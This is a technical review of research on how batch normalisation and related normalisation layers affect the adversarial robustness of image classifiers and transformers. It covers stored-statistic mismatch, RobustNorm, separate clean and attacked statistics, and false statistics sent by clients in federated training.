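One of the smaller gaps, the 5.9 points between the 8-layer VGGs with and without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, is unreliable. Galloway and colleagues measured it with an attack that limited the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. They set this limit high enough to include every image that the pixel limit allowed, so the best attack under it should do at least as much harm. Yet the network without batch normalisation kept 65.6% accuracy, compared with 52.9% under the pixel limit,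 so the search evidently missed damaging images.

Gradient masking might also have made the networks without batch normalisation seem more robust than they are. To check this, Galloway and colleagues took two 11-layer ImageNet networks, one with batch normalisation and one without, and tested each on adversarial images prepared using the other. The network without batch normalisation had a top-1 accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 42.4% for the network with it. The difference in robustness therefore doesn't depend on attacks that follow the target's own gradients.

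### Learning rate, clean accuracy and regularisation

If two sets of networks differ only in whether they use batch normalisation, and the gap in robustness persists over several random starts, then adding batch normalisation caused the gap under those training settings. The SVHN experiment comes close to this, with five random starts and one learning rate. It measures the total effect of adding batch normalisation, which may act through faster learning, larger weights or different features.

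The same training settings can also affect networks with and without batch normalisation differently. Doubling the weights that feed a batch-normalised channel doubles its mean and standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, can therefore shrink those weights without simplifying what the network computes. Smaller weights also make each training step relatively larger, and halving them has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Galloway and colleagues do not state the weight decay for their VGG networks, and they had no training details for the ImageNet networks, which they downloaded ready-trained.

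Clean accuracy is harder to control for because batch normalisation itself raises it, and more accurate networks may be easier to fool for other reasons. The MNIST result addresses this objection best, since clean accuracy was almost equal and the robustness gap was still 44 points. On CIFAR-10, the result depends on which networks are compared. An 8-layer VGG with batch normalisation and an 11-layer VGG without it both reached about 90.4% on unaltered images, and the network without it was 13 points more accurate under attack. But an 11-layer VGG with batch normalisation reached 91.2% on unaltered images and 43.8% under attack, while a 13-layer VGG without it reached 91.7% and only 40.3%. Both comparisons are confounded by depth, but the second shows that leaving out batch normalisation does not guarantee more robustness at a given accuracy.

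The experiments also cover only networks that can train without batch normalisation. With a standard initialisation and no batch normalisation, Galloway and colleagues could not train a VGG deeper than 13 layers, and one of their ten attempts at 13 layers failed.

### Weight decay and image size

Earlier work had suggested that networks become easier to fool as images gain pixels. Galloway and colleagues tested this by enlarging the MNIST digits from 28 pixels wide to up to 112. For a model with a single linear layer, accuracy under attack fell to a third of its original value at 56 pixels and a tenth at 84. When they added weight decay and raised its strength roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, accuracy under attack stayed between 96% and 100% of the original at every size, and clean accuracy fell by little more than 1%.

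Enlarging an image in this way adds no information. At double the width, each original pixel becomes four copies. A linear classifier could split each original weight equally among the four and be exactly as accurate and robust as before, but ordinary training is not guaranteed to find this solution. The weights on the four copies always receive the same gradient, so any random differences between their starting values remain. These differences cancel out on real images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the four pixels separately. Weight decay shrinks the differences (to a tenth or less over the training run at 56 pixels), which probably explains much of its effect.

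The next table gives the results for the network with two hidden layers. Each pixel could again change by at most 0.1 in the paper's units.

| Image width | Weight decay | Clean accuracy, without / with the layer | Accuracy under attack, without / with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | None | 97.95% / 97.88% | 66.7% / 22.9% |
| 56 | None | 98.19% / 98.22% | 53.2% / 8.6% |
| 84 | None | 98.27% / 98.28% | 47.6% / 6.1% |
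| 56 | Yes | 97.62% / 96.23% | 87.9% / 66.2% |
| 84 | Yes | 96.99% / 93.30% | 87.9% / 65.1% |

Galloway and colleagues concluded that using weight decay in place of batch normalisation removes the link between image size and vulnerability. The figures suggest that weight decay removes this link whether or not batch normalisation is present, since enlarging the images from 56 to 84 pixels made almost no difference to the robustness of either network trained with weight decay. Batch normalisation still lowered robustness by about 22 points at both sizes, so it has a harmful effect that weight decay does not cancel.

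### The exploding-gradient argument

Galloway and colleagues connect their results to *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019), which proves that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in untrained networks. The proof is for very wide, fully connected networks with random weights and no skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged). In such networks, each channel's values follow a Gaussian distribution, and after enough layers every pair of inputs in a batch is equally similar. Each further layer then multiplies the gradient by the same factor.

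For ReLU networks and large batches, a short calculation gives the factor:

1. Normalisation gives the values in each channel a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. ReLU sets half of them to zero, which leaves a variance of $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.34$.
3. The next layer takes random weighted sums. If the squared weights in each sum add up to 1, the sums also have a variance of 0.34 across the batch.
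4. Normalisation divides by the square root of 0.34 to restore a variance of 1. On the way back, this division multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.34.
5. ReLU blocks the gradient at half of the values, which halves its mean square.

The mean squared gradient therefore changes at each layer by a factor of

$$\frac{1/2}{\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx1.47,$$

and the typical gradient grows by a factor of 1.21. That makes it about 46 times larger after 20 layers and 14,000 times larger after 50. Without normalisation, doubling the variance of the initial weights would exactly offset the loss at ReLU. With it, larger weights also enlarge the standard deviation that the layer divides by, so they change nothing. Yang and colleagues found that activation functions closer to a straight line slow the growth but do not stop it.

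The argument seems relevant to adversarial examples because a large gradient with respect to the pixels means that a small change to an image can change the loss a lot. But the theorem describes networks before training, and Yang and colleagues found that a single training step evens out the gradients considerably. A larger gradient also doesn't necessarily make a network more vulnerable. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten can enlarge the gradient of the loss, but every predicted label stays the same, including those of attacked images.

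Galloway and colleagues' results fit the argument poorly. The MNIST network had a single batch normalisation layer, so no effect could build up over depth, yet it showed the largest gap. In the CIFAR-10 networks with 8, 11 and 13 layers, the gap was 15, 10 and 12 points, with no sign of exponential growth. Batch-normalised networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers kept 28.5%, 28.9% and 30.0% accuracy under attack. Exploding gradients do help explain why very deep batch-normalised networks without skip connections fail to train.

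*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that sensitivity to the input itself, measured as the largest ratio of output change to input change, can grow exponentially with depth. This holds even in a network without ReLU whose weights only rotate or reflect the data. The proof compares two nearly identical batches. One has no spread along some direction of the feature space, while the other has a very slight spread along it. Normalisation enlarges this slight spread layer by layer, but the first batch still has none, so the outputs end up far apart.

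The proof relies on statistics recomputed from each batch. It does not cover stored statistics, which would make the same network a single fixed linear map. Soleymani and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Noise that added new directions to an image lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the directions the image already used. The noise was random, so the results show where networks are sensitive but not how much harm an optimised attack would do.

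### Useful but fragile features

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, offer a different explanation: the layer helps networks to learn features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y\,f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if the average of

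$$\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)$$

is also positive, where $\delta$ ranges over the changes an attacker may make. A fragile feature passes the first test and fails the second. A faint texture might identify cats in most photographs, for example, although a change too small to see could erase it.

Benz and colleagues also found that batch normalisation reduced robustness. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 1/255, it lowered accuracy under attack from 49.3% to 36.4% for a ResNet-50 and from 63.2% to 56.1% for a 16-layer VGG. They used the same learning rate and weight decay with and without batch normalisation, but clean accuracy was two to three percentage points higher with it. Their ImageNet VGG networks came from the same public library as those of Galloway and colleagues, so those results are not an independent replication.

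Layer, group and instance normalisation also made most of the networks easier to fool. Under an attack that limited the overall size of the change, the VGG kept 34.0% accuracy without normalisation, 28.6% with batch, 28.9% with layer, 26.7% with group and 13.4% with instance normalisation. Only batch normalisation shares statistics between inputs, so sharing cannot be the whole cause. The results also count against relying entirely on the explanation proposed in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) that attacked images no longer fit the stored statistics.

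Benz and colleagues built a dataset in which only fragile features predict the label. They altered each image slightly until a trained ResNet-50 assigned it a randomly chosen class, then used that class as its label, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation began to learn these labels after about 25 passes through the data, while one without it never did better than chance. In another dataset, the robust features pointed to one class and the fragile ones to another. The network with batch normalisation first followed the robust features, with agreement peaking at about 80%, and later switched to the fragile ones. The network without it followed the robust features throughout.

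This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but it is not conclusive. Benz and colleagues used the same training settings with and without batch normalisation, so a network that failed to learn without it may just have needed a different learning rate or initialisation. The dataset's fragile features also came from a ResNet-50, which normally includes batch normalisation, so a network without it might rely on other fragile features that the dataset lacks.

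Benz and colleagues also measured how much the loss gradient changes direction when they add a little noise to an image. It changed more in networks with batch normalisation, even in a comparison with Fixup networks of nearly equal clean accuracy. This can make networks with batch normalisation look more robust than they are under a weak attack. The fast gradient sign method, for example, takes a single step along the gradient in a straight line, so it works badly where the gradient soon changes direction. Under this attack with a limit of 4/255, the 16-layer VGG kept 51.3% accuracy with batch normalisation and only 23.3% without it, which on its own would suggest that batch normalisation improves robustness.

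Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, asked whether a normally trained network also contains robust features. They took a ResNet-20 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained only its batch normalisation layers, which hold 0.15% of the parameters. Under attacks with perturbations limited to 8/255, the error fell from 99.8% to 70.5%, compared with 58.4% for a network trained adversarially from the start. Error on unaltered images rose from 4.1% to about 30%. When they trained only these layers and left the other weights random, the error under attack stayed at 98%.

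The learned scales in the fine-tuned network suggest that it had partly switched off some channels, presumably the most fragile ones. Walter and colleagues assume that batch normalisation favours fragile features, but their experiment cannot test this because they do not train a network without batch normalisation. The experiment does show that a batch-normalised network can have enough robust features to be moderately robust.

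*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports a parallel result outside adversarial attacks. ResNets with batch, layer, group or instance normalisation all memorised incorrect CIFAR-10 labels more readily than ResNets without normalisation. This fits the view that normalisation helps a network learn any pattern that lowers the training error, including those its developer would prefer it to ignore.

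### Removing the layer from adversarial training

Adversarial training adds another possible problem, because many versions mix unaltered and attacked images. The two kinds produce different means and variances, but a batch normalisation layer uses one set of statistics for both. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that leaving out the unaltered images improved robustness the most. Keeping separate statistics for the two kinds, or using group normalisation, also gave strong robustness.

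In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed batch normalisation altogether. They trained on ImageNet, weighting unaltered and attacked images equally, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. All the networks had the same learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of training passes. AutoAttack, in the last column, combines two stronger versions of projected gradient descent.

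| Network | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, batch normalisation | 52.65% | 10.55% | 3.78% |
| ResNet-26, instance normalisation | 56.78% | 11.06% | – |
| ResNet-26, no normalisation layers | 70.13% | 12.24% | 5.04% |
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| ResNet-50, no normalisation layers | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

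(The paper's abstract gives 23.56% instead of 22.45% for the last network.)

Clean accuracy rose by 15 to 17 points. Robustness improved less, and the gain depended on the attack. ResNet-50 gained about nine points under projected gradient descent but only three under AutoAttack, which left fewer than one image in ten correctly classified.

These networks differ in more than the batch normalisation layer. Their replacement design normalises the weights instead of the features, by subtracting the mean of each row of weights and fixing its spread. Replacing batch with instance normalisation is a narrower change that also stops images from sharing statistics, and it raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-26 by only four points. This comparison probably understates the harm from mixed statistics, because instance normalisation lowered ImageNet accuracy in Benz and colleagues' ordinary training.

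Keeping separate statistics for unaltered and attacked images has a practical drawback, since the operator cannot know whether a new image is an attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-26 that used the statistics for unaltered images had 69.71% clean accuracy but 0% under a strengthened version of projected gradient descent. Giving the statistics for attacked images 90% of the weight raised accuracy under attack to 6.27% but cut clean accuracy to 57.08%. The network without normalisation layers reached 70.13% clean accuracy and 6.34% under attack, and it did not require the operator to choose between statistics.

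When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on attacked images, batch normalisation made no visible difference to robustness. Both the fragile-features and mixed-statistics explanations predict this, the first because adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile features, and the second because training no longer mixes clean and attacked images. The result therefore doesn't favour either explanation, but it does mean that the claim that batch normalisation causes vulnerability must be limited to certain kinds of training.

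### Newer work

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports the same trade-off as the older experiments. Removing batch normalisation made its convolutional networks more robust, but noticeably lowered their accuracy and made them harder to train. It also points out that limiting how much each convolutional layer can amplify its input may not help if the next normalisation layer amplifies the output. With stored statistics, a normalisation layer amplifies any channel whose learned scale is larger than its stored standard deviation. Soleymani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zeise and Vlaar as further evidence that batch normalisation has a large effect on robustness.

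These direct tests mostly use convolutional image networks rather than transformers, the design behind current language models. For years, a fair comparison was difficult because deep networks were hard to train without normalisation. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) describes transformers that perform as well without normalisation layers as with them, mostly with the same training settings. Attacking both versions of such a transformer would allow a test in which clean accuracy, learning rate and regularisation all match closely.

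## Experiments on stored statistics that do not fit the inputs

Awais and colleagues attribute the weakness of batch-normalised networks to a mismatch between the stored statistics and attacked images. An attack shifts the values entering each normalisation layer, so on this view the stored statistics fail for the same reason they fail on foggy images.

Awais and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 test images with projected gradient descent, passed them through a 20-layer ResNet and compared each batch's means and variances with the stored ones. The same channels tended to differ from their stored values in batch after batch, which sampling error alone would not explain. The researchers did not plot the same comparison for clean batches, so it is unclear how much of the difference the attack caused.

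### Replacing the stored statistics

They then recomputed the statistics on each attacked batch of 128 images, without retraining any weights. If the hypothesis is right, this should restore some of the lost accuracy. The table shows accuracy with stored and with batch statistics, for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and the 20-layer ResNet on the other datasets.

| Images | Perturbation limit r | Clean accuracy, stored / batch | Accuracy under projected gradient descent, stored / batch |
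|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2% / 99.1% | 7.7% / 69.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 93.7% / 93.6% | 1.5% / 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1% / 87.2% | 23.1% / 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9% / 58.7% | 7.3% / 18.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7% / 63.5% | 4.4% / 19.0% |

Batch statistics raised accuracy under attack on every dataset, even where they lowered clean accuracy. The gain varied with the network. On CIFAR-10, it was 26 percentage points for a ResNet-50 but only 4 for a 16-layer VGG.

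#### What the attacker optimised against

Awais and colleagues do not state which statistics the network used while the attacker computed the alterations. Researchers usually attack a network in its normal inference mode, with stored statistics. If Awais and colleagues did this and then switched to batch statistics, they tested the images on a slightly different network from the one attacked. Adversarial examples often lose some of their effect when moved to another network, so accuracy could have risen even if the batch statistics fitted the inputs no better than the stored ones.

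Two further tests would separate these explanations. One is to normalise the attacked images with statistics from a fresh batch of clean images. These statistics would fit the attacked images no better than the stored ones do, so a similar rise in accuracy would mean that changing the network had disrupted the attack. The other is to let the attacker compute gradients through the batch statistics. Wu and colleagues have shown how much damage an attacker can do that way.

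The size of the gain also suggests that the mismatch is not the whole explanation. Awais and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that have no stored statistics at all. Under the same attack, accuracy was 29.0% without normalisation, 30.1% with layer normalisation and 39.0% with Fixup initialisation. If outdated statistics were the only extra weakness of batch normalisation, correcting them should bring the network to about this level, but batch statistics took it to 46.6%. Either the switch also disrupted the attack, or batch statistics remove a shift that harms the other networks too. (The network without normalisation is a poor reference point, because it had a tenth of the learning rate and a clean accuracy of only 82.9%.)

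#### A batch with no benign images

The attacker altered every image in the batch (a contamination fraction of 1), which makes the repair look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose the attack shifts a channel by $g$ in every altered image. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch is altered, the batch mean moves by $\varepsilon g$, which leaves the altered images off-centre by $(1-\varepsilon)g$. The shift disappears at $\varepsilon = 1$, but more than 99% of it remains when only one image in 128 is altered. At fractions between these, batch statistics partly correct the altered images and push the benign ones off-centre by $\varepsilon g$.

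The experiment applies to a service whose inputs all come from attackers, or to a single attacker who submits a full batch. It therefore does not show whether batch statistics protect ordinary users from an attacker in the same batch.

Awais and colleagues also found that recomputing the statistics helped less after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack by a relative 102% in a normally trained network and 31% in an adversarially trained one. They attribute the smaller gain to the adversarially trained network's stored statistics, which already include attacked images. But adversarial training also adjusts the weights so that attacks change the features less, which would narrow the gap between the stored statistics and those of the attacked inputs.

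### RobustNorm

Batch statistics need a large batch, which an operator may not have. Awais and colleagues therefore designed a new layer, RobustNorm, which replaces the standard deviation with a power of the range:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\bigl(\max_k x_k-\min_k x_k\bigr)^{p}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the batch mean. The value of $p$ was set to 0.2 because training converged fastest there. A second version uses the stored mean but still takes the range from the current batch.

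Networks trained with RobustNorm were much more accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 20.8% to 72.3% for a 38-layer ResNet and from 51.5% to 79.3% for the 16-layer VGG. On ImageNet it rose from 4.4% to 20.5%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. But ordinary batch normalisation reached 19.0% on ImageNet with batch statistics, so the new formula may have contributed very little there.

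The results for the version with a stored mean fit poorly with the hypothesis. If an outdated mean caused much of the vulnerability, restoring it should have lowered RobustNorm's accuracy under attack. Instead, that accuracy rose from 67.5% to 72.1% for the ResNet-50 and changed by less than four points in the other networks. An outdated variance could still contribute to the vulnerability.

#### Mean and range as estimators

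RobustNorm's mean and range both have a breakdown point of $1/n$, so neither is robust in the statistical sense. The range is even more sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation because it depends only on the two most extreme values.

Because the range is raised to the power 0.2, a thousandfold increase in the range increases the divisor only about fourfold. However, the small power also removes a safeguard of ordinary batch normalisation, whose standard deviation grows in step with the mean and so keeps the benign outputs bounded. The next table uses the earlier example of 160 benign Gaussian values and 40 identical malicious ones. "Contrast" is again the output for a benign 1 minus the output for a benign −1.

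| Malicious value | Ordinary batch normalisation: benign 1 (contrast) | RobustNorm: benign 1 (contrast) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 (2) | 0.72 (1.43) |
| 5 | 0 (0.91) | 0 (1.33) |
| 20 | −0.37 (0.25) | −1.61 (1.07) |
| 100 | −0.47 (0.05) | −7.52 (0.79) |

RobustNorm preserves more of the difference between benign images but lets the attacker shift them all by any amount. For large malicious values $M$, the benign outputs approach $-\varepsilon M^{1-p}$, which is unbounded when $p < 1$. In the last row, every benign value is far below zero, so a ReLU after this layer would set them all to zero. With a stored mean, the benign input of 1 would become 0.40, because the attacker could only increase the range.

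Awais and colleagues chose the range partly because it can remove outliers. That would be reasonable at $p=1$, where every output lies between −1 and 1. But at $p=0.2$, the layer reduces a malicious value of 100 only to about 32, whereas ordinary batch normalisation would reduce it to 2.

The "Robust" in RobustNorm therefore refers to accuracy on adversarial examples. Even the evidence for that is incomplete, because Awais and colleagues do not describe an attack adapted to the new layer. Another standard attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack, cut the 38-layer ResNet's accuracy to 29.2%, although it may have made larger changes to the images. In the journal version of the study, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization*, Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae (2023) call RobustNorm "first steps towards a solution".

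### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

A developer who trains on both clean and attacked images can store separate statistics for each kind. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, by Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille, measured the effect on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Under a targeted attack of 2,000 steps, the network was 20.9% accurate when clean and attacked images shared statistics and 38.3% accurate when the statistics were separate. Training only on attacked images gave 39.2%, and training on both kinds with group normalisation gave 39.0%.

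The harm from sharing statistics depended on the attack used in training. When Xie and Yuille cut the attack from 30 steps to 10, accuracy fell to 3.2% with shared statistics but only to 32.8% with separate ones.

They found a smaller mismatch in networks trained only on attacked images. At the end of training, the variances of individual batches still differed from the stored variances in some channels, so normalisation was slightly different in use than in training. Normalising with the stored statistics during the last ten passes through the training data raised accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 42.2%. Because training used no clean images, this gain cannot come from separating clean images from attacked ones.

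In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used the same idea for the opposite purpose, to improve accuracy on clean images by also training on attacked ones. Mixing the two with shared statistics lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 79.0% to 77.0%, whereas separate statistics raised it to 79.8%. But EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, improved either way, from 84.5% to 85.1% with shared statistics and to 85.2% with separate ones.

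#### Choosing a set at inference

New images are not labelled as clean or attacked, so the operator has to choose one set of statistics for all inputs. Xie and colleagues discard the set for attacked images after training because they care only about clean accuracy. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) instead normalises all inputs with the set trained on attacked images. When Xie and Yuille evaluated each set separately, the set for clean images gave 79.3% clean accuracy, while the set for attacked images gave 64.4% clean accuracy and nearly all the robustness.

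An automatic detector could choose a set for each image, but an attacker would then try to fool the detector as well.

#### Statistics or learned scale and shift

In these experiments, a separate "set" includes the layer's learned scale and shift as well as its mean and variance. To find out which pair matters, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated one pair at a time in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*). The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

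| Mean and variance | Scale and shift | Set used at inference | r = 8/255: clean / attacked | r = 16/255: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | – | 88.1% / 7.0% | 93.7% / 0.5% |
| Separate | Separate | Attacked | 82.8% / 46.2% | 61.8% / 23.1% |
| Separate | Separate | Clean | 94.9% / 0.1% | 94.2% / 0.0% |
| Shared | Separate | Attacked | 81.9% / 44.6% | 60.0% / 23.4% |
| Separate | Shared | Attacked | 85.5% / 43.0% | 55.9% / 10.6% |
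| Separate | Shared | Clean | 89.2% / 43.0% | 86.4% / 0.0% |

A separate scale and shift gave nearly the full benefit at both limits. Separate statistics gave almost as much at 8/255 but much less at 16/255. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) also concludes that separate statistics are unnecessary and reports high clean and robust accuracy with shared statistics and separate scales and shifts. The usual explanation, that a mixture of clean and attacked images has no suitable mean and variance, therefore cannot account for most of the effect.

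The last row is also relevant to Awais and colleagues' hypothesis. At 8/255, the network was equally accurate on attacked images whether it used statistics from clean or attacked images. In another experiment, at 16/255, Zhang and colleagues normalised attacked training images with statistics from clean images, and clean training images with statistics from attacked images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% when the statistics matched the images. A network can evidently learn to work with mismatched statistics, but they could still harm a normally trained network, which has not been trained with them.

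Zhang and colleagues dispute the evidence that clean and attacked images have very different statistics. Xie and Yuille had plotted the stored means and variances for the two sets of images and found them far apart, but they used separate scales and shifts for each set, which changed the inputs to later layers. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for both sets, the statistics were close, and random noise of equal size caused a similar difference. A comparable plot by Wang and colleagues has a larger problem because it compares two separately trained networks with different weights.

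The table also qualifies Xie and Yuille's claim that sharing is safe at smaller perturbation limits and on small datasets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network with everything shared kept 49.8% accuracy under ten steps of projected gradient descent, about the same as the other networks. Its accuracy dropped to 7.0% only under AutoAttack.

### Malicious training data

In all these experiments the developer chose the attacked images. An outsider who contributes training data can also distort the stored statistics, but the same data changes the weights, and hardly any published experiments separate the two effects. An operator with some clean images could separate them by recomputing the statistics on those images with the weights fixed, then attributing any damage that disappears to the statistics.

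Research on backdoors, hidden rules that make a network misclassify any input with a certain trigger, is related to this problem but does not include this test. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that a batch of identically labelled inputs can overwhelm the running statistics. This would hinder the attacker, so the proposed attack alters only part of each batch. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) defends against backdoors by replacing corrupted batch normalisation layers, but this does not separate the effects of the mean and variance from those of the learned scale and shift.

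### False statistics in federated training

In federated learning, participants called clients train a shared network on their own data, and a server combines their updates. If the network uses batch normalisation, each client also sends a running mean and variance. A malicious client can report false numbers without having to find images that would produce them.

Guerraoui, Pinot and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning*. Ten clients trained a small network on CIFAR-10, each with images almost entirely from one class. Three of the clients (ε = 0.3) sent the negative of each mean they should have reported.

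In the ordinary scheme, clients normalise with their own batch statistics during training, and the server averages the running statistics for later use. Accuracy was about 30% without an attack and stayed near 10%, the level of chance, under attack. Training does not use the false means for normalisation, so they should harm only the finished network's predictions. This experiment therefore comes closest to testing stored statistics alone. However, the settings list a robust version of the training algorithm for these runs, so the server may also have treated the clients' gradients differently.

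Guerraoui and colleagues also propose a scheme in which all clients normalise with shared running statistics. To calculate the shared variance, the server averages the clients' variances and adds the spread between their means, a term the ordinary scheme leaves out. Without an attack, this raised accuracy to about 80%, even when each client held a single class. Under attack, accuracy approached 70% early in training and then fell. Because false statistics also affect training in this scheme, the result does not separate their effect from that of the weights.

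In the shared scheme, the error builds up over successive rounds. Suppose every client's batches have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in some channel, and the newest batch has a weight of 0.1 in the running average. If the shared mean starts at 1, seven clients report 1 and three report −1, so the new shared mean is 0.4. The next round starts from 0.4, and the mean falls to 0.18 and eventually to 0.06. The server also counts the disagreement between clients as real spread, which raises the variance to about 3.

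Flipping the sign of a channel's mean has little effect when the mean is near zero, as it often is in networks that normalise before ReLU. Guerraoui and colleagues' network normalises after ReLU, so the values it normalises are never negative. Their means therefore tend to be further from zero, and flipping them has a larger effect.

With the median of the clients' statistics in each channel instead of their average, the shared scheme performed almost exactly as well under the attack as it did without malicious clients. It also withstood two stronger attacks, which Guerraoui and colleagues borrowed from research on false gradients. None of the three attacks searched for the statistics that would most reduce accuracy. If all three malicious clients report very high means, the median lies between the fifth and sixth of the seven honest values instead of at the fourth. This shift is small when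 clients have similar data but could be large when each holds a different class.

Newer work mostly uses the statistics to detect attacks. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) describes a server that excludes updates from clients with unusual running statistics, because planting a backdoor with unfamiliar kinds of images shifts those statistics. This shows that the statistics can reveal such an attack, but not how much harm the shifted statistics do by themselves. *Population Normalization for Federated Learning* (2025) notes that honest clients' means and variances also differ greatly when their data differ, so a strict filter risks excluding honest clients whose images are merely uncommon.

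## Evidence on normalisation within a single input

Layer, group, instance and root-mean-square normalisation compute their statistics from one input at a time, so one person's input can't alter the statistics applied to another's, as it did in Wu and colleagues' attack on shared batches. In a small test of that attack on ImageNet-C, five malicious images in 200 imposed the chosen label in 92% of attempts when the attacker could see the benign images, and still did so in 64% when the attacker could not.

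Extreme values can still distort the statistics of the input that contains them. In an adapting network, one person's input can also change the weights used to process another's.

### One large feature among many

In a transformer, layer normalisation takes the $d$ features of one token and gives them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Before the learned scale and shift, the outputs $z_1,\dots,z_d$ therefore add up to 0 and their squares add up to $d$. If one output is $z$, the other $d-1$ must add up to $-z$, and their squares add up to at least $z^2/(d-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. This gives

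$$z^2+\frac{z^2}{d-1}\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |z|\le\sqrt{d-1}.$$

With $d = 768$ features, no output can exceed 27.7, however large the input. As one feature grows, its output approaches this limit and all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{d-1}$, or −0.036.

The formula for a contaminated variance also applies here, with ε = $1/d$. If the other features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the large one has the value $M$, then

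$$\sigma^2=\left(1-\frac1d\right)\left(1+\frac{M^2}{d}\right).$$

| Large feature $M$ (768 features) | Divisor σ | Output for the large feature | Remaining contrast between the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 9.4 | 94% |
| 30 | 1.47 | 20.3 | 68% |
| 100 | 3.74 | 26.7 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 36.1 | 27.7 | 3% |

A single feature has to reach about $\sqrt{3d}$ to halve the contrast, which is 48 for 768 features and 111 for 4,096. If 40 of the 768 features are large, each has to reach only about 8.

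Root-mean-square normalisation responds to a single large feature almost identically to layer normalisation. Its maximum output is $\sqrt d$ instead of $\sqrt{d-1}$, the other outputs tend to 0, and the divisor for a feature of 100 is again 3.74. The two layers differ when many features move together. If an attacker could add 5 to every feature, layer normalisation would subtract the shift and its output would not change. Root-mean-square normalisation would divide by $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1, shrinking the differences between features to about a fifth of their size without the shift.

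A large feature also makes the layer less sensitive to small changes in the same token. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that root-mean-square normalisation amplifies a small change by at most the largest learned scale divided by the token's root mean square. With learned scales of 1, a feature of 100 lowers this limit from 1 to 0.27. The same limit applies to backpropagated gradients, so a gradient-based attack gets a weaker signal through such a token, which could make the network look more robust than it is.

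Many transformers normalise only the copy of the features that enters each block, while a skip connection carries the originals around the block. The skip connection therefore preserves the smaller features, but each later normalisation shrinks their copies for as long as the large feature remains.

#### Patches in images

In an image network, the number of values used to compute each statistic determines how much damage a patch does and how far that damage spreads. Suppose a layer has 256 channels with 14 × 14 positions each, and a patch covering 2 × 2 positions raises one channel's values to 30 at those positions. All other values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

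| Layer | Values behind each statistic | Channels affected | Remaining contrast outside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance normalisation | 196 | 1 | 23% |
| Group normalisation, 16 channels per group | 3,136 | 16 | 68% |
| Layer normalisation | 50,176 | 256 | 97% |

Instance normalisation limits the damage to one channel but protects that channel less than the other two methods do. A patch that produces extreme values in all 256 channels would reduce the contrast to 23% under any of the three.

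Transformers usually normalise each token separately, so a patch that falls within one token cannot alter another token's statistics at the first normalisation layer. It can alter them only after attention has mixed information from different tokens. Similarly, when a language model reads a document written by somebody else, the document's tokens can alter the statistics of other tokens only after attention.

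### What a median would change

Replacing only the mean with a median would hardly help against one large feature. In the example with a feature of 100, the mean moves by just 0.13, and nearly all the damage comes from the change in the standard deviation. MedBN uses the mean squared deviation from the median instead of the variance, but the two are almost equal in this example.

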